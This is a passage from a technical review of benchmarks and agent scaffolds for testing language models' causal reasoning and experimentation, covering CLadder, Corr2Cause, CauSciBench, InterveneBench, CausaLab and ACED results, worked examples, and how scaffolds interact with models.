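The obvious objection is that the models had already seen the answers. The pairs came from a public collection, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, and many are common knowledge. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that models had memorised other popular causal graphs, which makes it more plausible that they had memorised these pairs too. Zečević and colleagues add that some of the answers are doubtful. One pair, for example, is the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk.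 The collection's creators do not guarantee that every answer is correct.

Recall can be very useful in an analysis, though it is a weakness in a test of reasoning. Someone deciding whether to adjust for exercise needs to know whether exercise affects supplement use or the other way round. The data cannot show this, but a model that recalls the answer can supply it. The danger is that the model will answer just as fluently when its training text was wrong or when nobody has studied the question.

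### Tests that state the causal facts

Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two benchmarks that make recall less useful by putting the necessary facts in the question. The first, CLadder, generates questions automatically. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question combines a causal graph with a query at one of Pearl's three levels. A program computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template turns the question into English.

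A simplified item might say that tutoring affects whether students pass an exam, and that nothing else affects both tutoring and passing. It might also say that 40% of students pass without tutoring and 65% pass with it. The association-level question is whether tutored students are more likely to pass. The intervention-level question is whether tutoring students would raise their chance of passing. The counterfactual-level question is whether the tutored students would have been less likely to pass without tutoring. Comparing the two pass rates answers all three questions because there is no confounder.

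*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that the original scores were 52.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.0% for GPT-4, when guessing would give about 50%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested newer models. The table shows the percentage these models got right overall and on deterministic counterfactuals, where each effect follows from its causes with certainty.

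| Model | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Simple classifier | 86.8 | 48.6 |

GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored 94.1% on questions that replace familiar nouns with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal facts contradict common sense, so its answers didn't come from memorized facts about the world.

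Clarke and colleagues think the models had instead learned patterns in the question generator's output, which has been public since 2023. The simple classifier in the table uses no knowledge of causation. It learned from generated questions to predict the answer from features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". In one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". Deleting the background conditions and the causal graph lowered the scores of five frontier models by at most 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the questions lacked probabilities needed to calculate the answer.

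These results show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but they don't show that the models used only shortcuts. If a question doesn't mention a confounder, comparing the two percentages is a sensible guess, and a model that reasons correctly from a graph might well make it when the graph is missing. The classifier was no better than chance on deterministic counterfactuals, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. Reasoning also added 9 to 15 points to the overall scores, which would be surprising if the models were only comparing two numbers or noticing a "not".

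Clarke and colleagues also report that every commercial model scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar set of counterfactual questions. These scores aren't strong evidence that the skill fails to transfer, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored almost the same, while the classifier trained on CLadder scored 79%. The models received what the paper calls a "one-word prompt", and something about the setup may have hidden real differences between them.

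Jin's second benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. The model can assume that there are no hidden variables and that no correlation cancels out by coincidence. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, then A must directly cause C. If C caused A instead, whatever linked C to B would also link A to B. But if A and B do correlate, and become independent once we know C, the claim does not follow, because A could cause B through C, B could cause A through C, or C could cause both.

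GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 29 on this test, compared with 20 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of valid claims that a model identifies with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) GPT-4 is now very old, so its score is mainly of historical interest. The task is also ideal for a tool, because three variables allow only 25 causal graphs without loops. A short program can discard the graphs that contradict the stated correlations and check whether the claim holds in all the rest.

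As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, tests like CLadder measure whether a model can make an inference when the question contains all the information it needs. Ordinary writing is less likely to include all of it. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026) tested models on extracting causal relationships from academic papers, and the best model's average F1 was only 0.535 out of 1.

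### The steps of a causal analysis

With real data, the calculation is usually a small part of the work. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, in *CauSciBench*, use an example from a study by the economist David Card. The data cover young American men in 1976 and include their wages, years of education, and whether there was a four-year college in their county. The question is how education affects earnings. An analysis has five steps:

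1. **Choose the quantity.** Here it is the effect of one more year of education on the logarithm of wages. The analyst also has to decide whose wages are of interest.
2. **Identify it.** This means finding a way to express the causal effect in terms of things the data can show. Ability may raise both education and wages, and the data do not record it, so adjusting for the recorded variables is not enough. Card used the nearby college as an instrument, something that affects education but affects wages only through education.
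3. **Choose an estimator.** In the simplest case, the analyst divides the difference in wages between men with and without a nearby college by the difference in their education.
4. **Compute the estimate and its uncertainty.**
5. **Check the assumptions.** The data can show whether a nearby college really goes with more education. They can't fully show that it has no other effect on wages.

In symbols, with Z for a nearby college, X for years of education and Y for log wages, the simplest estimator is

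(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

Suppose men near a college have 0.4 more years of education and log wages 0.053 higher. The estimated effect of education on log wages is then 0.053 / 0.4, or about 0.13 per year. The benchmark's reference answer, taken from the published study, is 0.132 with a standard error of 0.049, so the plausible range is about 0.04 to 0.23.

Code can do the fourth step, the testable parts of the fifth, and most of the third once the design is settled. The first two steps depend on knowledge that isn't in the table. The columns don't show that ability is missing or that colleges make a good instrument.

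### What happens when models get real data

Acharya and colleagues tested the whole process on more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. They compared four ways of prompting a model, including the ReAct loop. The table shows GPT-5-mini's F1 score, out of 100, for choosing the right method.

| Prompting | Published studies | Textbook and classic data | Simulated data |
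|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.6 | 85.4 | 89.0 |
| Written reasoning | 53.8 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning as a program | 49.6 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| ReAct | 51.8 | 82.5 | 65.8 |

ReAct did worse than a direct answer on all three kinds of data. A loop helps when each observation gives the agent information it needs, as when it opens a cabinet in ALFWorld, but running another regression doesn't show which regression was appropriate. OpenAI's o3 also finished its code less than half the time with ReAct, which may explain part of the problem.

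On published studies, four OpenAI models picked the right outcome variable 93 to 95% of the time and the right treatment 78 to 84% of the time, but the right control variables only 49 to 55% of the time. They often fell back on ordinary regression, which would not account for ability in Card's example. *CauSciBench* identifies the choice of method as the main bottleneck.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how much code helps in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. They simulated 75 datasets containing classic statistical traps, such as a drug that appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. Ten models analysed the data either by reading it or by writing and running code. GPT-4o graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and on a sample of answers its scores were close to those given by three statistics students. The table shows average scores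 in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | All traps, reading | All traps, code | Confounding, reading | Confounding, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 17.3 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Code helped most with confounding, where a model has to compare subgroups and can easily miscount if it only reads the rows. But with code, o4-mini did worse on counterfactuals, on effects that pass through an intermediate variable, and on identifying the direction of causation. Mistral 7B did worse overall because its programs often failed. Du and colleagues found that letting such models debug once brought them back to about their earlier level.

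The questions came in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, while the hardest just asked whether the treatment had an effect. Without code, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% on the easiest to 17.8% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. Running an analysis therefore partly made up for the missing hints, perhaps because the subgroup results revealed the confounding. The easiest version doesn't test whether a model can work out that it should adjust for a confounder such as age, because the question tells it to.

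In a separate example, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. So the causal knowledge that helps a model choose a design can also override the evidence.

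### Designing a study without data

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) tests the second step almost on its own. It uses 744 published studies of policies such as tax cuts and medical insurance. The model receives a description of the policy and the available data, but not the data itself or a causal graph. It has to choose one of five methods, define the treated and comparison groups, and list the variables. A language model then scores the design by its similarity to the published one. The main test uses 74 studies published in 2025, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

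GPT-5.1 did best among 12 models working alone, with a score of 0.578 out of 1. It scored higher on the older studies, at 0.746, which Shi and colleagues attribute to memory of the published papers.

They also built a scaffold called STRIDES, which divides the work into seven steps, each with its own prompt to the same model. The model first proposes a theory of how the policy works, then chooses a method and variables, and then looks for suitable data sources. Next, it writes a small artificial dataset with the expected effect built in, then writes and runs the analysis. Acting as a critic, it then looks for violated assumptions and can send the design back. Finally, it writes up the result.

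STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665. Generating six designs and keeping the one in which the model was most confident used about as many tokens but scored only 0.620, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. The critic seems to matter, since removing it lowered GPT-5.1's score to 0.623 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.652 to 0.550.

It is less clear how much STRIDES improved the choice of method. In the paper's main results, GPT-5.1's accuracy on this choice rose only from 49% to 52%, but the error analysis implies a rise from about 51% to 70%. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Always choosing that method would have been right 57% of the time. GPT-5.1 alone did worse than that, and GPT-5.1 with STRIDES did better only if the 70% figure is correct.

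These scores may understate the models' ability, because researchers could often study a policy with more than one sound design, but only the published one earns credit on the test. The models in all three benchmarks also date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

### Why the design step resists tools

Tools have helped agents most on tasks where mistakes produce clear signals. A plan checker identifies the action whose precondition fails, and a test suite shows which test failed. But a causal analysis with the wrong control variables usually runs without an error and returns a precise-looking number, so an agent that relies on error signals to catch mistakes will accept the result.

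Scaffolds can add signals of their own. *Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to choose a method, runs diagnostic tests, and changes the method if the tests fail. With difference-in-differences, for example, an agent can check whether the two groups' outcomes were already diverging before the policy began.

The critic in STRIDES has a harder task because its data are artificial. A trend test on artificial data can reveal a bug or a contradiction in the design, but it can't show how real regions were developing before a tax cut. Shi and colleagues found three cases where the artificial data made a wrong method look right. They also suggest that the need for runnable code led the agents to choose minimal designs with too few controls. With STRIDES, the score for control variables rose for GPT-5.1 but fell for seven of the other eleven models.

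*CausalVerify* (2026) helps locate such failures. The model must commit to a design before it sees any data, and in one version the benchmark then replaces that design with a correct one. If the model now gets the final estimate right, it can do the computation, and its earlier failure was in the design.

Even a good design can rest on an assumption that no diagnostic can check. If ability affects both schooling and wages but nobody measured it, an agent cannot recover it from the table by writing more code. The agent can look for an instrument, as Card did, or ask someone who knows how the data came about. It can also calculate how strong the unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away the result, and leave the reader to judge whether a factor that strong is plausible.

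## Finding causes by experiment

An agent that can change something and observe the effect doesn't have to rely on other people's records. As in the supplement example, one experiment can distinguish between causal graphs that fit the same records equally well. How much agents benefit depends on which experiments they choose and how they interpret the results.

### What an experiment adds

Suppose X and Y are each 1 half of the time, and they agree in 80% of cases. X could be a coin flip that Y copies 80% of the time. Y could be the coin flip and X the copy. Or a hidden variable Z could be the coin flip, with X always copying it and Y copying it 80% of the time. All three mechanisms produce the same joint frequencies, so records of X and Y cannot show which is right. Experiments can:

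| Mechanism | How often Y is 1 after we set X to 1 | How often X is 1 after we set Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 80% | 50% |
| Y → X | 50% | 80% |
| X ← Z → Y | 50% | 50% |

An experiment that sets X distinguishes the first mechanism from the other two, and one that sets Y distinguishes the second from the third. The mechanisms can also occur together. For example, X might affect Y while Z affects both X and Y, and the experiment that sets X would still measure the size of X's effect on Y.

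With more variables, some experiments are much more useful than others. Suppose A, B and C all correlate, and A and C become independent once we know B. As in Corr2Cause, this pattern fits three graphs: A → B → C, C → B → A and A ← B → C. Changing B distinguishes all three at once, because it affects only C in the first, only A in the second, and both in the third. Changing A affects the other variables only in the first graph, so if neither of them changes, two graphs remain.

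### Can a model learn to experiment by reading?

Language models learn mostly from fixed text, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such training can still prepare them to experiment. A model can't learn the causal graph of a new system from old records, but it can learn a procedure for finding the graph and apply it when allowed to act.

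The argument divides the task in two. First, the agent experiments by setting each variable in turn. This is easy to imitate because the sequence is the same for every graph. Second, the agent uses the results to reach a goal. By then it has all the information it needs, so it can in principle choose the right action.

They tested this with a small neural network that imitated an expert's recorded actions. Every episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable once, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E, so the network had to discover an effect it had never seen.

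The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best policy much more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations. In a follow-up, it needed to intervene at test time rather than only observe. The network also learned to experiment only on the five relevant variables out of ten when a cue marked them, including in combinations absent from its training.

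Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It could extend an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt contained examples of experiments along with explanations and reasoning.

This is a good reply to the claim that models trained on text can only be causal parrots. It also suggests that a scaffold might contribute very little, perhaps just a tool for running experiments. But the network was trained on an endless supply of flawless experiments on small systems where it could set every variable. Ordinary text contains far fewer complete investigations, and many of them are badly designed. The paper therefore shows that a model can learn to experiment from passive data, but not that any particular language model has done so.

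### Do agents use what they find?

An agent can run experiments and ignore the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested for this by scrambling the results. Their agent had to find genes that strongly affect some property of a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, it chose 128 genes out of more than 18,000 and received their measurements from existing data. In the scrambled version, the researchers randomly reassigned the measurements among the genes, so the numbers were still realistic but no longer showed which genes mattered.

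The table shows the average number of hits across five datasets.

| Model | True results | Scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Choosing genes at random would find about 30. Claude did much better than that, so it evidently knew something about which genes to try, but the experiments did not improve its choices. The true results did contain useful information, at least in some datasets. On one of them, a standard statistical method found about 148 hits, while the Llama agent found 39. (On another, the same method found only 23 and the agent 44.)

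Gupta and colleagues recommend dividing the work. In their own scaffold, the language model proposes a few promising candidates, and a simple program fills the rest of the batch with similar ones. This scaffold did better than the original agent, and about as well as or better than the statistical methods.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes sending feedback through a separate statistical model, so that its effect is measurable. It counts an agent as passing the scrambling test only if the agent's selections change. The table uses a different standard, because selections can change without improving. A similar test in *FGSS-BO* (2026) scrambled only the feedback that a scaffold used to update its written hypotheses. The final result was slightly better with true feedback, but with six runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

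The three models in the table are old, and two of them are very small. Current models do learn from feedback in some settings, since GPT-6 Astra could not otherwise have worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games respond the same way every time and a gene screen is noisy, so the test is worth repeating with newer models.

### Predicting well with an incomplete graph

An agent might also learn enough from its evidence to make a prediction without finding the whole mechanism. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores prediction and finding the mechanism separately in a simulated laboratory. A hidden structural causal model determines the properties of crystals, such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. The agent receives a few records of earlier crystals and can adjust one property at a time on a test crystal. It must then predict the resonance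 frequency of a different crystal that follows the same equations. The simulator draws a new causal model for every task, so remembered facts about crystals don't help.

At every step, the agent writes down the arrows it believes in and an equation for the frequency. The graph score is F1 again, this time for arrows. It combines precision, the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of the true arrows that it lists:

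F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true graph has nine arrows and the agent lists three of them and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5. An arrow listed in the wrong direction counts as an error.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on graphs with six variables.

| Evidence | Correct predictions (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
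|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 records | 90 | 0.990 | 0.316 | 0.469 |
| 20 records | 92 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.471 |
| 20 interventions | 82 | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.311 |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Yang and colleagues rightly conclude that correct predictions are not enough to show that an agent has recovered the mechanism, but 92% accuracy with an F1 of 0.471 is not as bad a result as it looks. With 20 records, every arrow the model listed was correct, and it found all the arrows that pointed to the frequency. It left out arrows among the other properties, which the prediction didn't require because the agent could read those properties of the final crystal directly. Leaving them out may even have been sensible, since observation often can't show which way such arrows run.

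The score also depends on what the model writes down. On four-variable graphs with interventions alone, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly in some settings, yet its written hypotheses scored only about 0.32 on the arrows pointing to the frequency. It could hardly have calculated the right answers without identifying what the frequency depended on, so its hypotheses probably left out some of what it had found.

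Interventions revealed much more of the graph when the model also had records. Adding 20 interventions to the same five records raised recall from 0.316 to 0.778. Prediction accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of only five of the 50 tasks.

The smaller GPT-5-mini was more likely to stop too early. On four-variable graphs it solved 48% of the tasks, and both its successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed interventions unused. In the failed runs, its final equation often contradicted its earlier measurements. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the model had to check its hypothesis against its own data before answering. This step provided no new information, but it raised success to 60%. GPT-5.2 solved 94% of the same tasks without the check.

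Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a good sequence of interventions that had already been carried out, instead of letting it choose its own. Correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, while the graph score fell from 0.793 to 0.728. They take the fall in graph score as evidence that choosing experiments helps an agent recover the graph. But the drop is small, and the much larger gain in prediction suggests that choosing experiments poorly was one of the model's main problems.

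### Competing with a classical algorithm

Statisticians had algorithms for this kind of work long before language models existed. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared two language models with one such algorithm, PC. PC starts with a possible connection between every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are independent, or become independent once the values of some others are known. It then assigns directions to the remaining connections where the observations determine them.

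To resolve the rest, the researchers added a simple rule. The program intervenes on the variable with the most undirected connections by raising it well above its average, then checks which neighbours move. Neighbours that move are effects, and the rest are causes. The program repeats this with other variables until it runs out of interventions.

The benchmark has 48 graphs of four to seven variables, with no hidden confounders. A directed arrow counted only if it was correct. The scores are percentages averaged over all the graphs.

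| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with the intervention rule | 66.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no interventions | 38.9 | 34.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 22.9 |
| Random graph | 35.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 |

PC left many arrows undecided, but the ones it did decide were usually right. The language models guessed more often. GPT-5.4 did no better than a program that drew graphs at random. The random program's score is high because the true graphs have so many arrows that a random graph will get some right.

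Sonnet appeared to do slightly worse when it could intervene, which should not happen if an agent uses interventions well. Each experiment gave it only 10 to 25 samples, so it may have misread noisy results and replaced correct guesses with wrong ones. The difference may also be due to chance. On the two levels with the least data, Sonnet with interventions beat the algorithm, whose statistical tests need more samples to work well.

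The models could not write code, so they had to judge the numbers by reading them. Deb and colleagues gave them tools for computing correlations and testing independence, but Sonnet's F1 fell to 28.0 and GPT-5.4's to 18.8. With the tools, the models ran more tests, intervened less, and committed to fewer arrows. Deb and colleagues describe their results as more an audit of the benchmark than a verdict on language models, which seems fair because they tested only two models with one prompt design each. The comparison still shows that a short, fixed procedure for choosing interventions can beat a language model that must devise its own.

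### An argument that the decision belongs outside the model

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that this weakness is built into how language models learn. Their setting is Corr2Cause. As the number of variables grows, two of its lists of correlations can be almost identical word for word and still call for opposite answers. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers is at most

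*B* κ √(2δ)

Here *B* limits the size of the learned weights, κ limits the size of the model's internal representations, and δ measures how different the two representations are. They estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so going from 6 to 24 variables cuts the largest possible difference to a quarter.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions and is weak evidence about current reasoning models. The proof assumes that training hardly changes the model's internal representations, and Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that training that does might remove the obstacle. It also assumes that the reasoning for the right and wrong answers differs only in the last few words, but a model that works through the independence tests step by step would produce quite different text in the two cases. A model can also choose correctly from a small difference in score, as long as the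 difference favours the right answer.

Their scaffold, A-CBO, is interesting even if the theorem doesn't apply. The language model proposes up to eight causal graphs. A program then finds the question whose answer would best separate them, such as "Does C change if we set A?", asks the same model three times, and takes the majority answer. The program multiplies each graph's probability by 0.9 if the graph agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it disagrees, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two graphs start at 50% each, an answer that agrees with only one of them moves them to 90% and 10%, and a second answer in the same direction moves them to about 99% and 1%.

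With this scaffold, GLM-5.1's F1 score on Corr2Cause rose from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above the 92.0 of a small model trained on about 200,000 examples. This suggests that GLM-5.1 could answer small causal questions much more reliably than large ones, and benefited from a program that kept track of the answers.

However, calling A-CBO "interventional" is misleading, because it doesn't run any experiments. Its answers about interventions come from a model that has read only the correlations. If the correlations leave two graphs equally possible, as in the example of A, B and C, then asking the model can't settle which is right. Asking repeatedly would only make the program more confident in the model's guess.

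Roy and Parbhoo also report a large advantage for A-CBO over trained models on graphs with 7 to 24 variables. But the correct answer to every question in that test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. A-CBO's score of 83.2% therefore shows little about whether it can recognise a causal relationship when there is one.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*ACED*, 2026) ran real experiments in simulated worlds, using much newer models. In the first of their two sets of tasks, the agent is told what to find out. For example, it might have to choose how to change a screening programme to detect more disorders early without increasing false alarms. It has four turns, in which it can request records or run interventions.

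The researchers compared four agent designs. The first guesses without any data. The second requests data and reasons from summaries. The third can also write code to analyse the data. The fourth, which they call modular, has separate stages for planning, analysing, interpreting and designing the next experiment. The table shows the share of tasks solved by some of the 17 models. The scores for guessing come from a somewhat larger set of tasks.

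| Model | Guess | Reasoning | With code | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The modular design helped Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra did no better with it than by guessing. Chen and colleagues report that some models lose accuracy because writing code uses up their few turns. Consistent with this, when they limited the amount of data instead of the number of turns, the agents with code improved for eight of the nine models. The modular agents improved for only four of the nine, so a lack of turns may not be the main reason why the modular design failed. The comparison between models is slightly uneven because a content filter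 forced the researchers to change the prompts for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

GPT-6 Astra came first on the harder set of tasks, so its score of 0.41 doesn't mean that it is bad at causal investigation in general.

### Repairing a broken system

In these tasks, the agent has to decide for itself what to investigate. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. It has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find out what went wrong, and then it recommends a fix.

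In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs at about 12 pulses per day, but the best rate is 25.6. The shortfall makes a nutrient unavailable to the plants and damages their leaves. Some other treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the harvest only because of when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

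A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement, which in this greenhouse means reaching about 1,005 grams. An answer is accepted if the fix passes and the agent explains the cause well enough. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of the 54 test worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done so well when the question was specified, had its answers accepted in under 4%.

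The worlds have nine kinds of hidden structure, each of which breaks a different way of inferring causes from correlations. The table shows how often the recommended fix passed, as a percentage.

| Hidden structure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
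| The records cover a selected sample | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only a middle dose works | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Agents handled confounding fairly well when they could experiment, though it had caused them much trouble when they could only analyse existing data. An agent that tests a control directly doesn't have to know what confounds its effect.

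Worlds with two independent causes were much harder. Each repair recovers only part of the loss, so an agent that tests one control at a time will get some improvement and may treat that repair as the full answer. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of 18 attempts (6%). The subgroup worlds also contain a second cause. In three of them, Opus 5.5 identified exactly which units to treat but did not repair the other cause.

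### Where the investigations stopped

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each investigation got. The figures below are percentages of first runs.

| Model | Tested a useful control by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
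| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a useful control, but in half of their investigations they never tried the right dose or combination. Opus 5.5 often failed earlier, by not testing a useful control on its own or by adjusting it in the wrong direction. Across all the models, agents that tested a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Unlike the agents in the gene experiments, these agents used their results. Their main difficulty was searching among possible fixes.

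A simple script fixed 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53% over three runs. The script collected one batch of records, ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions, and searched for the best dose of the most promising ones. It used correlation only to decide what to test, and relied on experiments to find what worked. It can't explain what went wrong, and it never fixed a world with two independent causes or a subgroup.

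The comparison puts the agents at a slight disadvantage. Chen and colleagues assigned causal roles to the controls at random so that the agents could not infer the answer from knowledge of real greenhouses. This is a cleaner test of experimenting, but it removes the main advantage a language model would have over a script in a real greenhouse.

The script also kept all its data, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, unless they wrote code to reread the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra received the full history of its investigation, its acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run, and its fixes passed in 65% of worlds instead of 50%. Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rate rose from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly benefit. Sol's rate varied from 22% to 43% between identical runs, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

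Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15. Some of the failures therefore came from the limits on memory and experiments, which scaffold builders can often relax. But longer memory alone did not solve the problem of two causes, and a better scaffold might need to prompt the agent to check how much of the loss its fix has left unexplained.

### Writing the causal model into the scaffold

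The agents described so far had to work out for themselves what causes what. *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026) makes this a fixed part of the scaffold. The paper tests the approach in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 goals, such as collecting coal or defeating a skeleton.

Before each action, the scaffold prompts a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to list the things in view that matter for the current goal and draw arrows showing which ones affect others. For example, an arrow might run from a skeleton to the player's health. The scaffold adds these arrows to the description of the game, and the model then chooses an action.

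A second part of the scaffold tests that action against three alternatives in a copy of the game: doing nothing, doing the opposite, and doing something at random. If *r* is the reward for the chosen action and *r*′ the reward for an alternative, the scaffold computes

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r* − *r*′)</sup>)

for each alternative and averages the three values. The model has to reconsider if the average is 0.5 or less. Suppose the chosen action earns nothing, one alternative earns 1 and the others earn nothing. The three values are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.42, so the model reconsiders. It also reconsiders when all four actions earn nothing, because the average is then exactly 0.5. Since the test compares only immediate rewards, it can't recognise a step that pays off later, such as gathering wood for a tool.

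The full method scored 20.4% after a million steps of play. It scored 16.4% without the arrows, 17.8% without the comparison of actions, and 15.6% without either. Human experts scored 50.5%. SPRING, a rule-based system that Fu and colleagues include for reference, scored 27.3% with no training steps.

Both parts seem to help, but in different ways. The copy of the game provides a small experiment before every move, which gives real information about consequences, much as running tests on a copy of a program does for a coding agent. The arrows contain only the language model's existing assumptions, which the method doesn't check by experiment. They may help because they are correct, or because writing them makes the model focus on skeletons. Scrambling the arrows, as Gupta and colleagues scrambled the gene results, would help distinguish these explanations.

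## How much of an agent's result is due to the scaffold

The modular scaffold in the ACED experiments helped Claude Opus 5.5 and hurt GPT-6 Astra. If Chen and colleagues had tested only one of these models, they would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about the scaffold. To separate the model's share of a result from the scaffold's, researchers have to run several models in each of several scaffolds, with the same tasks and computing budget.

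### How to separate the shares

The table below shows invented results for such an experiment, as percentages of tasks solved.

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 55 | 60 | 57.5 |

If the model and the scaffold contributed independently, we could predict each score by adding their contributions. Model A and the elaborate scaffold are each 2.5 points above the overall average of 57.5, so together they would score 57.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 62.5. They actually score 70, and the extra 7.5 points are the interaction between them.

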